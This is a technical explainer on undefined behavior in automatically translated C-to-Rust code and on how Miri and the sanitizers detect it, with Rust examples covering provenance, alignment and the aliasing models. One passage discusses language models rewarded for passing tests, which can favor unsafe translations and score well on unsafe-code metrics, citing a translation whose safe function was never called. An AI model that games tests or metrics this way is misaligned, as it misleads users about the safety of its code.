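# Miri and the sanitizers as tests for undefined behavior in translated Rust

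## Undefined behavior and how it gets into translated Rust

Rust is a systems programming language whose compiler rejects most programs that could misuse memory. C has no such protection, and much important software is written in C, so several groups have built tools that translate C into Rust automatically. Some of these tools apply fixed rules, some prompt a language model, and some do both. Their output often contains code that the Rust compiler cannot check. Such code can have undefined behavior, a kind of error after which the program may do anything, including print the right answer and pass its tests.

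Miri and the sanitizers check for undefined behavior while a program runs. Miri is an interpreter that runs Rust code on a model of the language and stops at an operation that breaks the language's rules. The sanitizers are compiler options that add run-time checks to a native program, each for one class of error. AddressSanitizer checks for accesses outside live memory, MemorySanitizer for uses of uninitialized memory, and ThreadSanitizer for data races, in which two threads access the same memory without synchronization and at least one of them writes.

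### Undefined behavior

An operation has undefined behavior (UB) if it breaks a rule that the compiler assumes the program keeps. Jung, Kimock and colleagues (2026), in *Miri*, the paper in which the tool's developers describe it, start from an example of three lines. With the variable renamed, it reads:

```rust
let n: i8 = unsafe { MaybeUninit::uninit().assume_init() };
assert!(n < 0 || n == 0 || n > 0);
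println!("{n}");
```

An `i8` is a signed 8-bit integer. The first line sets aside one byte, writes nothing to it, and then uses `assume_init` to declare, falsely, that the byte holds a valid value. The second line checks something true of every integer, but the program stopped with a failed assertion when Jung and colleagues built it with optimizations under version 1.88 of the Rust compiler. When they moved the print statement up one line, the failure disappeared and the program printed 0. Deleting the print statement produced a quite different error message.

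This happens because Rust treats uninitialized memory as a separate abstract state, not as an unknown number, and using it as an integer is UB. The optimizer therefore does not have to use the same number in all three comparisons. Nothing in the processor corresponds to this state, so stepping through the machine code is a poor way to find the mistake. The mistake is in the first line, but the symptom depends on what else the compiler does with the lines around it.

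UB is also a security problem. Jung and colleagues attribute around 70% of critical vulnerabilities to memory safety violations, and all such violations are UB.

The Rust Project's *Behavior considered undefined* lists what counts as undefined behavior (UB), including data races and producing an invalid value, such as a `bool` that is neither 0 nor 1, or an enum (a type with a fixed set of variants) whose stored number matches no variant. Assigning an invalid value or passing it to a function is already UB, even if the program does nothing else with it. The compiler relies on this rule to store an `Option<bool>`, which is either a `bool` or nothing, in a single byte, which only works because most bit patterns of the byte can never be a `bool`. The Rust Project warns that the list is not exhaustive and may grow or shrink, because Rust has no formal model of what unsafe code may do.

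Many bugs are not UB. The Rust Project's *What Unsafe Rust Can Do* counts deadlocks, memory leaks and integer overflow as "safe".

### Safe and unsafe Rust

Safe Rust is the part of the language in which the compiler guarantees the absence of UB. It does this using types and the borrow checker, which analyzes how long each reference stays in use and what else may access the same memory during that time. Code marked `unsafe` can perform five additional operations: dereferencing a raw pointer, calling an unsafe function (which includes C functions), using a mutable global variable, reading a field of a union, and implementing an unsafe trait. The rules against UB still apply inside an unsafe block, but the programmer or translation tool that wrote the code, rather than the compiler, is responsible for following them.

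Most of the trouble in translated code comes from the difference between raw pointers and references. A raw pointer, written `*const T` or `*mut T`, has almost no guarantees. It may be null, point to freed memory or overlap with other pointers; only an access through it has to be valid. A reference, written `&T` or `&mut T`, has to follow stricter rules, which the compiler relies on. It must be non-null, properly aligned and point to live memory from the moment it exists. While a `&T` is in use, nothing may change the memory behind it, except in special cell types. While a `&mut T` is in use, its memory may be read or written only through it or pointers derived from it. The exact aliasing rules are not yet settled.

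According to the Rust Project's *Overview of the compiler*, the compiler parses source text into a syntax tree, checks types on a simplified form of that tree, and then produces MIR, its middle representation. MIR breaks each function into short blocks of simple typed statements joined by jumps. The borrow checker runs on MIR. The compiler then turns MIR into LLVM IR, a sort of typed assembly language that many compilers emit, including the C compiler clang. The LLVM library optimizes the LLVM IR and emits machine code.

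Miri interprets MIR, while the sanitizers insert their checks in LLVM IR. Translating MIR to LLVM IR loses information; MIR still records, for example, that a given byte is a `bool`. Jung and colleagues point out that some UB may no longer be present in the program by the time a sanitizer adds its checks. They turn off MIR optimizations in Miri because those can also remove UB.

### Two kinds of translation

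C2Rust, the best-known rule-based translator, converts C into unsafe Rust that closely mirrors the original. Its stated aim is to preserve functionality, so that a test suite that passed on the C code also passes on the Rust. A language model instead translates according to what the code seems intended to do. It uses safe functions, references and library types where it can, and unsafe blocks elsewhere, sometimes where safe code might have worked. Other tools are hybrids, such as C2SaferRust, which runs C2Rust first and then has a model rewrite the result piece by piece.

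A small C function, made up for illustration, shows the difference. It adds one array into another:

```c
void add_into(int *dst, const int *src, size_t n) {
    for (size_t i = 0; i < n; i++)
        dst[i] += src[i];
}
```

A translation in the manner of C2Rust keeps both pointers as raw pointers and the loop as it was:

```rust
pub unsafe extern "C" fn add_into(
    mut dst: *mut libc::c_int,
    mut src: *const libc::c_int,
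    mut n: size_t,
) {
    let mut i: size_t = 0;
    while i < n {
        *dst.offset(i as isize) += *src.offset(i as isize);
        i = i.wrapping_add(1);
    }
}
```

A language model asked for idiomatic Rust that C code can still call might well write this instead:

```rust
fn add_slices(dst: &mut [i32], src: &[i32]) {
    for i in 0..dst.len() {
        dst[i] += src[i];
    }
}

pub unsafe extern "C" fn add_into(dst: *mut i32, src: *const i32, n: usize) {
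    let d = unsafe { std::slice::from_raw_parts_mut(dst, n) };
    let s = unsafe { std::slice::from_raw_parts(src, n) };
    add_slices(d, s);
}
```

A slice (`&[i32]`) is a reference to a run of elements together with its length. The second version is easier to read, and all its arithmetic is in a safe function, but it can cause UB where the first version doesn't. In C, `add_into(a, a, n)` legally doubles every element of `a`. The raw-pointer version handles this call correctly because raw pointers may overlap. The slice version creates a `&mut` slice and a `&` slice over the same memory and keeps both in use throughout `add_slices`, which is UB. In C, `add_into(NULL, NULL, 0)` does nothing because the loop never runs. In the slice version this call is also UB, because a null slice reference is an invalid value even at length zero.

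So less unsafe code does not have to mean less UB.

### Where the undefined behavior comes from

Translating an error or a harmless piece of C into Rust has four possible outcomes, and only two of them leave UB in the Rust code.

The translation may copy UB that the C program already had. If a caller passes an `n` larger than the array, the C function writes past the end, and so does the raw-pointer translation. The slice version has UB slightly earlier, when it builds a slice that extends beyond live memory. *C-to-Rust Fallacy* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) has the best measurement of this. It ran four translation tools on 116 small C programs, each with a known memory bug, from the Juliet suite of the US standards institute NIST. Of the 464 resulting Rust programs, 342 did not compile at first, and 51 still did not after automatic repair by a language model. In the 413 that did, 177 of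 the original bugs remained.

CROWN, which refactors C2Rust output by static analysis and leaves a pointer raw whenever its analysis is inconclusive, removed 4 bugs in 105 programs. FLOURINE, which prompts a model to translate the C directly, removed 109 in 116. These programs were written to contain bugs, so the figures show how often a translator carries a bug over into Rust, but they are weak evidence of how many bugs a translation of ordinary working C would contain. Chen and colleagues also tried real code bases, but the tools could not parse them.

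The translation may also introduce new UB, as in the overlapping slices above, where a mutable reference shares memory with another reference. Wrong lifetimes are another source of UB, including in code from rule-based tools such as C2Rust. Chen and colleagues describe a C function that calls `alloca` inside an `if` block and writes to the allocated memory in a loop after the block. Memory from `alloca` lasts until the function returns, but C2Rust replaced the call with a Rust vector in the same place, which Rust frees at the end of the block. The loop therefore wrote through a pointer to freed memory. C2Rust 0.21.0 fixed this.

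The example from a language model is worse in a way, because the prompt had asked for safe Rust and no raw pointers. The function's signature looks safe, but an unsafe block in its body allocates a string, hands it to a library type that frees it automatically, and then also frees it by hand.

Invalid values can enter translated Rust through conversions. A C enum variable can hold any integer of its underlying type, and C code tends to treat every nonzero integer as true. If a translation reinterprets such an integer's bytes as a Rust enum or a `bool`, instead of comparing or matching the integer, it has UB whenever the integer isn't valid for that type. Jung and colleagues give an example in which `transmute`, the unsafe operation that reinterprets bytes as another type, turns four bytes with every bit set into a struct whose `bool` field holds 255.

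Some behavior is undefined in C but defined in Rust. Signed integer overflow is the main example. If `dst[i] + src[i]` exceeds the largest `int`, the C program has UB. The Rust Project's *Behavior not considered unsafe* calls this overflow a programmer error but limits what can happen. A debug build must panic (stop with an error message and, by default, run clean-up code), and other builds either panic or wrap around in two's complement. Overflow therefore causes no UB in either translation of `add_into`. The translations can still behave differently from the C program, and a debug build can stop where a release build of the same code continues with a negative number.

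Safe Rust turns some errors into a panic in every build. Indexing past the end of a slice panics, as does unwrapping an empty `Option`. According to the Rust Project's *Operator expressions*, dividing an integer by zero and dividing the most negative integer by −1 also panic. If translated Rust code calls `add_slices` with a `src` shorter than `dst`, the access `src[i]` stops the program where C would have read a neighboring variable. This protection depends on how the model wrote the loop. If the model had paired the elements with `zip`, the loop would have ended at the shorter slice and returned a wrong sum without a panic or UB, so no tool that looks for UB would report the error.

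A panic can cause a new problem when C code called the Rust function. By default, a panic unwinds back through the chain of callers, running clean-up code in each. C callers are not designed to handle this, and Chen and colleagues count unwinding into them as UB. It accounts for 46 of the 77 new bugs that they attribute to the translators, and sometimes a panic that removes a null-pointer bug is itself counted as a new bug. Since version 1.81, the Rust compiler aborts the process at such a boundary unless the function's declaration allows unwinding. An abort is defined behavior, so this part of the count depends heavily on the compiler version. A few of the remaining 31 bugs are not UB either, only panics on inputs that the C program accepted.

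### What a dynamic check can tell

A static check examines the program text and tries to draw a conclusion about every possible run. Whether any execution of a program can have UB is undecidable in general, and ruling it out for a particular program takes formal verification and considerable expertise. Jung and colleagues describe the alternative of checking whether a single execution has UB. This is called a dynamic check, and Miri and the sanitizers all work this way.

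If every test for `add_into` uses two separate arrays, Miri correctly reports nothing for the slice version, because none of those executions contains UB. Repeating these tests or adding more with separate arrays gives no information about the overlapping call.

A dynamic check examines a program's operations as well as its result, which comparing outputs cannot do. In `add_into(a, a, n)`, each element depends only on itself, so the slice version will very probably double the array correctly in any build and match the C program's output. The call `add_into(a + 1, a, 3)` on an array of four ones shifts the overlap by one. The C loop uses each sum in the next step and leaves 1, 2, 3, 4. A compiler that assumes the two slices don't overlap may load all three source elements before it stores anything, which leaves 1, 2, 2, 2. If it doesn't, this test also passes, until a new compiler version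 or a change in the surrounding code produces the other result. Both calls have the same defect in every build, even when the output is correct.

Okhravi, Ogden and colleagues (2026) describe the tests for TRACTOR, a program of the US defense research agency DARPA for translating C into safe Rust, in *TRACTOR Benchmark for Evaluating C to Rust Translators*. A translation counts as functionally correct if its output, error output and return code match those of the compiled C program on every test. For a library, the resulting state must match too. They call this an empirical notion and claim no equivalence beyond what the tests cover. Automated scoring skips tests known to trigger UB in the C program, and the evaluators look at UB separately.

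This matters more when a language model is rewarded in training for passing tests. Two versions of `add_into`, one with overlapping references and one without, print the same thing and get the same reward, so training does not favor the one without UB. If the slice version compiles more often or is more like the Rust in the training data, training may even favor it. Penalizing unsafe code does not fix this, because the amount of unsafe code is a poor measure of UB, and a translation can score well on it without being safer. Okhravi and colleagues found a translation with a safe internal function and an unsafe wrapper that did all of the work itself and never called the safe function.

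## How Miri interprets a Rust program and detects undefined behavior

Miri can find UB that leaves a program's output unchanged, because it runs the program on a simulated machine that tracks information a processor doesn't: which bytes have a value, where each block of memory begins and ends, and which block each pointer came from. It checks every operation against this information, stops at the first one that breaks a rule, and reports the line of source code.

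### From source code to single steps

Miri comes with the nightly releases of the Rust compiler, and the command `cargo miri test` runs a project's existing tests in it. Miri uses the compiler's own parser, type checker and borrow checker, then interprets the program's MIR. By that stage the compiler has reduced constructs such as pattern matching to conditional jumps, so Miri has few kinds of statement to implement.

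Miri keeps MIR optimizations off because they can remove undefined behavior before Miri can detect it. For example, an optimizer may delete an out-of-bounds read if the program never uses the result.

The loop body of the raw-pointer version of `add_into` becomes roughly these steps (leaving out the overflow check of a debug build):

```text
t1 = offset(src, i)
t2 = *t1              // read 4 bytes as an i32
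t3 = offset(dst, i)
t4 = *t3 + t2         // read 4 bytes and add
*t3 = t4              // write 4 bytes
```

Suppose a test passes two arrays of four `i32` values each but sets `n` to 5. Miri runs the first four iterations without a report. In the fifth, `i` is 4, and `offset(src, i)` gives a pointer to the end of the array, which Rust allows. The next step tries to read four bytes from that position, but the array has none left, so Miri reports the error and stops. A native build would read whatever comes after the array and continue.

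### Memory, bytes and pointers

Miri's memory is a collection of separate allocations. Every local variable, heap block and global variable is an allocation, and so is every function, since pointers can point to functions. Each allocation has an ID number, a start address and an alignment, which must divide the start address evenly.

A byte in an allocation either is uninitialized or has a value from 0 to 255. A byte with a value may also have a provenance, which records the allocation that a pointer was derived from. A pointer consists of an address and a provenance.

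Jung and colleagues give an example of a memory with two allocations, on a machine with 8-byte pointers that stores the lowest byte first:

| Allocation | Start address | Contents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 16 | 0, 0, uninitialized, uninitialized |
| 1 | 32 | 16, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, each with provenance 0 |

Allocation 1 holds a pointer to allocation 0. Its eight bytes encode the address 16, and each byte also records that the pointer belongs to allocation 0, so Miri can rebuild the same pointer if the program copies the bytes elsewhere. The two zeros in allocation 0 have no provenance because they are only numbers.

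If the program reads the first two bytes of allocation 0 as a 16-bit integer, it gets 0. If it reads all four as a 32-bit integer, it has UB, because two of them have no value. If it reads allocation 1 as a pointer, it gets the address 16 with provenance 0. The program can move that pointer forward 16 bytes to address 32 with `wrapping_add`, a method that allows any distance. The memory at address 32 is initialized, but Miri rejects a read through the pointer because it still belongs to allocation 0, which covers only addresses 16 to 19.

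The real implementation stores this more compactly, using one bit per byte for initialization and a separate list for provenance. For memory that contains no pointers, these records take up only an eighth more space.

### A valid address with the wrong provenance

The same rule can make a program with seemingly harmless arithmetic fail. This is an example from Jung and colleagues, with some names changed:

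```rust
let mut x = 0u8;
let mut y = 1u8;
let px = &raw mut x;
let py = &raw mut y;

let distance = (px as usize).wrapping_sub(py as usize);
let q = py.wrapping_add(distance);   // y + (x - y)

unsafe {
    q.write(2);
    assert!(px.read() == 2);
}
```

Say `x` is at address 100 and `y` is at address 109. The distance is −9, and moving `py` by that distance gives address 100, so `q == px` is true. The program writes 2 through `q` and reads the same address through `px`. When Jung and colleagues built it with optimizations under version 1.88 of the compiler, the assertion failed.

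Because `q` comes from `py`, the compiler assumed that `q` may only access `y`. The write through `q` then cannot change `x`, so `px.read()` must still return 0. Without this rule, the compiler would have to assume that a write through almost any pointer might change `x`, and reload `x` from memory each time. Miri stops at `q.write(2)` and reports that the pointer is 9 bytes before the start of `y`'s allocation.

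*Module ptr*, the standard library's documentation for raw pointers, describes provenance as a permission that limits which addresses a pointer may access, when it may access them, and whether it may write. Because of the time limit, a pointer to a freed block stays invalid even if the allocator later places a new, separate allocation at the same address. The full definition of provenance is still open because it depends on the undecided aliasing rules.

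Some C programs do similar arithmetic when `realloc` moves a block of memory, adding the distance between the old and new blocks to every saved pointer into the old one. This is UB in C as well, though it usually works. If a Rust translation does it with `wrapping_add`, the adjusted pointers keep the provenance of the freed block, and the next access through them is UB. If it computes the distance with `offset_from`, that call is already UB because both pointers must come from the same allocation.

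### What Miri checks, and when

Jung and colleagues describe several bugs that Miri found in widely used Rust libraries, all since fixed. They call the list anecdotal evidence and not a systematic analysis. Programmers wrote this code by hand, so the bugs don't show how often translated code fails a check, but five of them illustrate the checks.

On every read or write, Miri looks up the pointer's allocation and checks that the allocation is still live and contains every byte of the access. For a use after free, the error message also gives the lines that allocated and freed the memory.

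This check uses the bounds of the whole allocation. If a struct has an 8-byte name followed by a flag, a write that runs past the name into the flag is still inside the struct, so it passes the check. If a translated program has its own memory allocator that divides one large block into pieces, an overrun from one piece into the next also passes because it stays inside the block. Miri catches some of these overruns by enforcing the aliasing rules, which limit some pointers to part of an allocation.

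Pointer arithmetic can be UB even if the program never uses the result. The methods `add` and `offset` require the pointer to stay within its allocation or just past the last byte, and Miri checks this on each call. TiKV, a distributed database, broke the rule because its developers thought bounds mattered only when the program accessed memory (bug 4). The check matters for C2Rust-style output, which uses `offset` for C's pointer arithmetic. A loop that walks backwards through an array and finishes with a pointer one element before the start has this error. C forbids such a pointer too, but ordinary tests of the C program rarely reveal the error.

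Miri checks that bytes are initialized when the program uses them as a value of some type, but not when it only moves them in a wrapper such as `MaybeUninit`, which permits uninitialized contents. It therefore stops at the first line of the earlier `assume_init` example. Bug 1 was of this kind: the debugging code for an iterator of `VecDeque`, the standard library's double-ended queue, tried to print uninitialized memory.

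Structs often contain padding, which is unused space between fields. When a program copies a struct, Miri marks the padding in the copy as uninitialized, because Rust doesn't promise to preserve it. C programs sometimes compare two structs byte by byte with `memcmp`. A translation that keeps this comparison may read uninitialized bytes, even if the program originally set the whole struct to zero.

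Alignment is a property of types as well as allocations. A `u32` usually has to be at an address divisible by 4, and Miri checks the address against the type on every access through a pointer. The `rand` library for random numbers read from unaligned addresses on x86 processors, and a comment in its code explained that x86 allows this (bug 2). Rust forbids such reads on all processors, and the optimizer may rely on that. According to the Rust Project, the pointer's type sets the requirement even when the program reads only one field. If a struct needs alignment 8, reading a single-byte field through a misaligned pointer to the struct is UB. C parsers that cast a position in a byte buffer to a pointer to a message header can easily create such misaligned pointers.

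Miri checks that a value is valid for its type whenever the program produces it. If the invalid value is inside a struct, Miri's error message names the field. A translation can fail this check when it gives a field a stricter type than the C code did. For example, C code often clears a struct with `memset`, which is harmless while the fields are raw pointers. If the translator changes one of these fields to a reference but keeps the `memset`, the struct will hold a null reference, and Miri will stop when the program next copies the struct as a value.

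Some library operations have conditions on their arguments, and Miri checks these at the call. `copy_nonoverlapping`, the Rust equivalent of C's `memcpy`, requires that the source and destination ranges do not overlap. Bug 3 concerned `posix_memalign`, a C function that the Rust standard library calls for some allocations. The function accepts only alignments that are a multiple of the pointer size, but for some small allocations with a comparatively high alignment, the standard library passed one that was not. The bug was discovered when Miri's developers implemented the function in Miri and made it check all the documented conditions.

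When a Rust program frees memory, it passes the allocator a pointer, a size and an alignment. The size and alignment must match the original request, and Miri checks them against its record of the allocation. The `rkyv` library allocated memory with alignment 16 and then converted it to a boxed byte slice (bug 5). A boxed slice automatically frees its memory using the alignment of its element type, which is 1 for bytes. C's `free` takes only a pointer, so a translation that switches from `malloc` to Rust's allocator has to supply a size and alignment that may not appear anywhere in the C code.

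At the end of the run, Miri reports any memory that is still allocated and not reachable from a global variable. A leak is not UB, but Miri treats it as an error by default. Many C programs leave their memory for the operating system to reclaim on exit, so a faithful translation of one can fail in Miri even if it has no UB. The option `-Zmiri-ignore-leaks` turns off the leak check.

Miri also checks for data races and for accesses that break the aliasing rules of references.

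### Casts from integers to pointers

C programs often convert a pointer to an integer and back, for instance to store a flag in the lowest bit of an aligned address or to pass the pointer through an interface that only takes integers. The integer holds the pointer's address but not its provenance, so it isn't obvious which memory the new pointer may access.

Compilers have trouble with this too. *Pointers Are Complicated III* (2022), a blog post on how Rust could define these casts, builds on an earlier example in which several optimizations each look correct but together break a well-behaved program. At least one of those optimizations therefore has to be removed or restricted further.

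Rust currently handles casts between pointers and integers with a model called exposed provenance. When a program casts a pointer to an integer, it "exposes" the pointer's provenance. When it casts an integer to a pointer, the new pointer gets some provenance that the program exposed earlier. The documentation for `with_exposed_provenance`, the function equivalent to an integer-to-pointer cast, doesn't specify which one the compiler picks. If no exposed provenance permits how the program then uses the pointer, the program has UB.

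Miri implements this in three steps:

1. When the program casts a pointer to an integer, Miri adds the pointer's allocation to a set of exposed allocations.
2. When the program casts an integer to a pointer, Miri does not guess where the pointer belongs. It marks the provenance as a wildcard.
3. When the program accesses memory through a wildcard pointer, Miri looks for an exposed allocation at that address. If there is none, it reports UB.

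In the example with `x` and `y`, the casts to `usize` expose both allocations. Suppose the program computed the address of `x` entirely with integers and then cast the result to a pointer, instead of calling `wrapping_add` on `py`. Miri would accept the write because the exposed allocation `x` is at that address. The rules don't clearly forbid this version either, since a suitable exposed provenance exists, but Rust doesn't guarantee that the compiler picks it.

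The wildcard also causes Miri to miss real errors. A program can expose two variables, cast the address of one back to a pointer, and then move the pointer to the other variable. No single provenance covers both, so this should be UB, but Miri searches again at each access and finds an exposed allocation each time. Rust's test programs for Miri include one called `should_be_ub`, with a comment that Miri doesn't detect the problem because wildcard pointers are too permissive. In translated code, Miri can miss an index error on a pointer that was cast from an integer if the access falls within another exposed allocation.

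A technical report of the C standards committee contains a stricter model that rejects such a program. That model resolves ambiguous cases based on how the program later uses the pointer. Jung and colleagues could not simply adopt it because they do not know how to combine this approach with Rust's aliasing rules, under which several provenances may permit the same access and the choice between them still matters. They chose to miss some bugs rather than report false ones, and they do not consider programs with these casts fully supported.

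By default, Miri warns at such a cast that it "might miss pointer bugs in this program", as shown in Rust's test files. Rust's *ProvenanceMode*, part of Miri's code documentation, lists two alternatives. The permissive mode works the same way without the warning. The strict mode stops with an error at the cast, so no wildcard pointers can arise. The error means only that Miri can't determine the provenance, not that the program has UB.

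A program can pass in strict mode if it never makes a pointer from an integer alone. Rust has methods that change the address of a pointer and keep its provenance. These two versions of a tagged pointer do the same thing:

```rust
// As in C: through an integer
let tagged = p as usize | 1;                 // exposes p's allocation
let q = (tagged & !1) as *const i32;         // wildcard provenance

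// With strict provenance
let tagged = p.map_addr(|a| a | 1);          // still a pointer
let q = tagged.map_addr(|a| a & !1);         // still p's provenance
```

Rewriting casts this way lets Miri check more of the program, and is usually easy when a pointer is only briefly converted to an integer and back. Rust also has an experimental compiler warning that finds the remaining casts. Some of these can't be rewritten. For example, a driver that accesses a hardware device at a fixed address has no earlier pointer to take the provenance from. Requiring every translation to pass in strict mode would therefore reject some correct programs.

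The permissive and default modes lose precision only for the pointers and memory involved in the casts, so an unrelated use after free in the same program still stops the run. Miri's Tree Borrows checker once did not support wildcard pointers, but *What's "new" in Miri (and also, there's a Miri paper!)* (Jung, 2025) reports that the checker now catches some aliasing bugs involving them.

### What Miri's developers claim

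Jung and colleagues claim that Miri is the first tool that can find "all de-facto Undefined Behavior in deterministic Rust programs". The claim covers only de-facto Undefined Behavior and deterministic programs. It also assumes that the aliasing checks are on, and it doesn't extend to integer-to-pointer casts or to native libraries that Miri can't interpret.

The developers say "de-facto" because Rust has no complete specification of UB for Miri to check against. Instead, they study how the compiler translates each construct and discuss its assumptions with the compiler team. Miri is meant to catch every violation of the assumptions that current compilers make and that can affect a program's correctness. Jung writes that today's compiler should correctly compile a program that passes Miri, but that a future compiler may treat the same program as having UB.

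The official rules are stricter in places than Miri's checks. The Rust Project requires a reference to point to a valid value, though it notes that this is still under debate. A `&bool` that points to a byte holding 2 breaks the rule as soon as it exists. By default, Miri checks only the reference itself, so it reports the byte only when the program reads it as a `bool`. The `-Zmiri-recursive-validation` option, which Jung and colleagues call highly experimental, extends the check one level behind the reference.

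"Deterministic" means that the program can run in only one way on a given input. Each run in Miri is one execution, with one order of threads and one choice of addresses. Even a single-threaded program isn't deterministic if it sorts objects by address, as C programs sometimes do. Miri's default run is repeatable because a fixed seed determines its random choices, but other executions of the program are still possible.

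There is better evidence that Miri gives no false reports than that it misses no UB. Jung and colleagues say that users regularly send them results that seem impossible to the user, and that the user is almost always mistaken. An earlier project generated random Rust programs and compared their behavior in Miri with that of the compiled code. It found many bugs in the compiler and none in Miri. But the project used Miri to ensure that the generated programs had no UB, so it tested whether Miri runs correct programs properly and did not test whether Miri detects UB. The claim that Miri catches all UB depends mostly on the developers' knowledge of the compiler, and they qualify it with "to the best of our knowledge".

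A test can fail in Miri even if the program has no UB, because Miri deliberately varies results that Rust doesn't fully specify. It adds small random errors to floating-point operations that have no guaranteed precision, and it sometimes makes a file read return only part of the requested data. A translated program can therefore fail a test that requires exactly the same digits as the C program. Miri has options to turn off both variations.

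### Passing by chance

Miri's normal alignment check uses the allocation's actual address in that run. Suppose a translated parser takes a pointer to the start of a byte buffer, casts it to `*const u32` and reads from it. A byte buffer can start at any address. If all addresses were equally likely, the read would be aligned in a quarter of runs, and Miri would correctly report nothing in those runs. Different seeds give different addresses, so running the test with several seeds makes it less likely that Miri misses the bug by chance.

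With the option `-Zmiri-symbolic-alignment-check`, Miri ignores the actual address and checks only the alignment that the program requested for the allocation and the position of the access within it. The requested alignment of a byte buffer is 1, so Miri reports the parser's read in every run. However, Jung and colleagues warn that the option causes false reports in programs that align addresses with their own integer arithmetic. C programs with their own allocators often do this, rounding an address in a large byte buffer up to the next multiple of 8 or 16. Miri can therefore report an error in a correct translation of such an allocator, so a report that appears only with this option needs a closer look before it counts as an error in the translation.

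A program can also pass because the compiler happens to arrange a struct the way the code expects. C programs often imitate inheritance by making one struct the first field of another and then casting between pointers to the two:

```rust
struct Shape  { kind: u32, id: u32 }
struct Circle { base: Shape, radius: f64 }

let s = circle as *const Circle as *const Shape;
```

In C, `base` is always at the start of `Circle`. Rust guarantees this only if the struct has the attribute `#[repr(C)]`, which a language model may leave out. Without it, the compiler may put `radius` first, and a read through `s` would interpret part of a floating-point number as `kind`. Miri uses the order the compiler chose. If `base` comes first, the program works and Miri reports nothing. If `radius` comes first, Miri may still report nothing, because those bytes are initialized and any bit pattern is a valid `u32`.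 The test then fails only if it checks the result.

The compiler option `-Zrandomize-layout` shuffles the fields of structs that have no fixed layout, which makes a test more likely to expose code that assumes a particular field order. Jung and colleagues turned it on when they ran Miri on a large collection of public Rust libraries. Miri can also interpret a program as if it were running on a different kind of machine, such as one that has 32-bit pointers or stores the most significant byte of a number first. C code that assumes a particular pointer size or byte order can pass every test on a desktop computer and fail on one of these other machines.

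## Aliasing rules: Stacked Borrows and Tree Borrows

The Rust compiler assumes that references obey strict aliasing rules, and it optimizes programs on that basis. Villani, Hostert and colleagues (2025), in *Tree Borrows*, begin with this function:

```rust
fn write_both(x: &mut i32, y: &mut i32) -> i32 {
    *x = 13;
    *y = 20;
    *x
}
```

In safe Rust, two mutable references that are in use at the same time never overlap, so the write through `y` cannot change `*x`. The compiler can therefore return 13 without reading `*x` again. Unsafe code can break this assumption by making both references from one raw pointer:

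```rust
let mut v = 42;
let p = &mut v as *mut i32;
let r = unsafe { write_both(&mut *p, &mut *p) };
```

Here `r` is 20 without the optimization and 13 with it. An optimization must not change the result of a program that has no UB. Rust's compiler developers want to keep this optimization, so the program has to count as having UB.

Safe Rust programs often contain two mutable references to the same memory, so aliasing rules can't simply ban them. If `a` is a `&mut i32`, then `let b = &mut *a;` creates a second mutable reference to the same integer. The borrow checker allows this as long as the program doesn't use `a` before it has finished with `b`. An aliasing model extends this idea to unsafe code by defining which pointers may still access which bytes at each point in a run.

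Rust has not yet chosen an aliasing model. Miri implements two proposals and uses Stacked Borrows by default, or Tree Borrows with the option `-Zmiri-tree-borrows`. In both, a pointer's provenance includes a tag, a number that Miri uses to tell apart pointers to the same allocation.

### Stacked Borrows

Stacked Borrows keeps a stack for each byte of memory. In the version that the blog post *Stacked Borrows 2* (2019) introduced, each item in the stack has a tag and one of three permissions (Unique, SharedReadWrite or SharedReadOnly). A pointer may access the byte only if the stack still contains an item that has the pointer's tag and permits the access.

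Creating a pointer adds an item. Rust's source code for Miri has these rules, where the parent is the pointer from which the program derives the new one:

| New pointer | Counts as | New item |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `&mut T` | a write through the parent | Unique, on top |
| `&T` | a read through the parent | SharedReadOnly, on top |
| `*mut T` from a reference | no access | SharedReadWrite, just above the parent |
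| `*const T` from a reference | a read through the parent | SharedReadOnly, on top |

Looser rules apply to types with interior mutability, such as `Cell`, whose contents a program may change through a shared reference.

On each access, Miri searches the stack for an item that permits it. If there is none, the program has UB. On a write, Miri removes everything above that item, except that a write through one SharedReadWrite item leaves neighboring SharedReadWrite items in place, so a program can alternate between several raw pointers. On a read, Miri only disables the Unique items above. In the `write_both` example, creating the second reference counts as a write through `p`, which removes the first reference's item. Using the first reference again is then UB.

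The rule for reads does not follow strict stack order. When a read disables a mutable reference, a raw pointer derived from that reference remains usable. According to a comment in the code, the standard library often creates a raw pointer and then creates and uses a shared reference, which would invalidate the raw pointer under a strict stack.

References that a program passes as function arguments also get a protector until the function returns. Invalidating a protected reference is UB at once, even if the function never uses it again. Freeing its memory is UB too, which matters for C functions that free their argument. A translator might write one like this:

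```rust
fn free_node(n: &mut Node) {
    drop(unsafe { Box::from_raw(n) });
}
```

This has UB under both models, because `n` must stay valid until `free_node` returns. If the function instead takes a `Box<Node>`, it may free the node, because boxes get a weaker protector that allows deallocation.

### Tree Borrows

Tree Borrows keeps a tree for each allocation. Each new reference becomes a child of the reference or variable the program derived it from. A raw pointer shares its parent's node. Every node has a state for each byte of the allocation, and an access can change the states of all the nodes in the tree.

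The effect on a node depends on who makes the access. An "own" access goes through the reference itself or through a pointer derived from it. Any other access, including one through its parent, is foreign. Rust's code for the permissions defines these transitions for references without a protector:

| State | Own read | Own write | Foreign read | Foreign write |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reserved | no change | Unique | no change | Disabled |
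| Reserved, interior mutable | no change | Unique | no change | no change |
| Unique | no change | no change | Frozen | Disabled |
| Frozen | no change | **UB** | no change | Disabled |
| Disabled | **UB** | **UB** | no change | no change |
| Cell | no change | no change | no change | no change |

A mutable reference starts as Reserved and becomes Unique when the program first writes through it. A shared reference starts as Frozen, or as Cell if its contents have interior mutability. Creating either kind of reference counts as a read of the memory its type covers, except for bytes that start as Cell.

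The Reserved state exists because of safe code such as `v.push(v.len())`. This code creates a mutable reference to `v` for the call to `push`, reads the length of `v` through another reference, and only then writes through the mutable one. This is a two-phase borrow in the compiler's terminology. Stacked Borrows treats such a reference like a raw pointer. Tree Borrows extends the two phases to all mutable references.

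The transition from Unique to Frozen lets compilers swap adjacent reads. If a foreign read disabled a mutable reference instead of freezing it, reading through the reference before the foreign read would be allowed, but reading through it afterward would be UB. With the Frozen state, both orders are allowed and leave the tree in the same condition.

The rules are stricter for function arguments. If a foreign read reaches a protected Reserved reference, Miri marks the reference as conflicted, and a write through it before the function returns is UB. A foreign read of a protected Unique reference is UB immediately, and so is any foreign write to memory that the function has used through the argument. Therefore, a write through a mutable argument and a foreign read of the same byte during the call are UB in either order.

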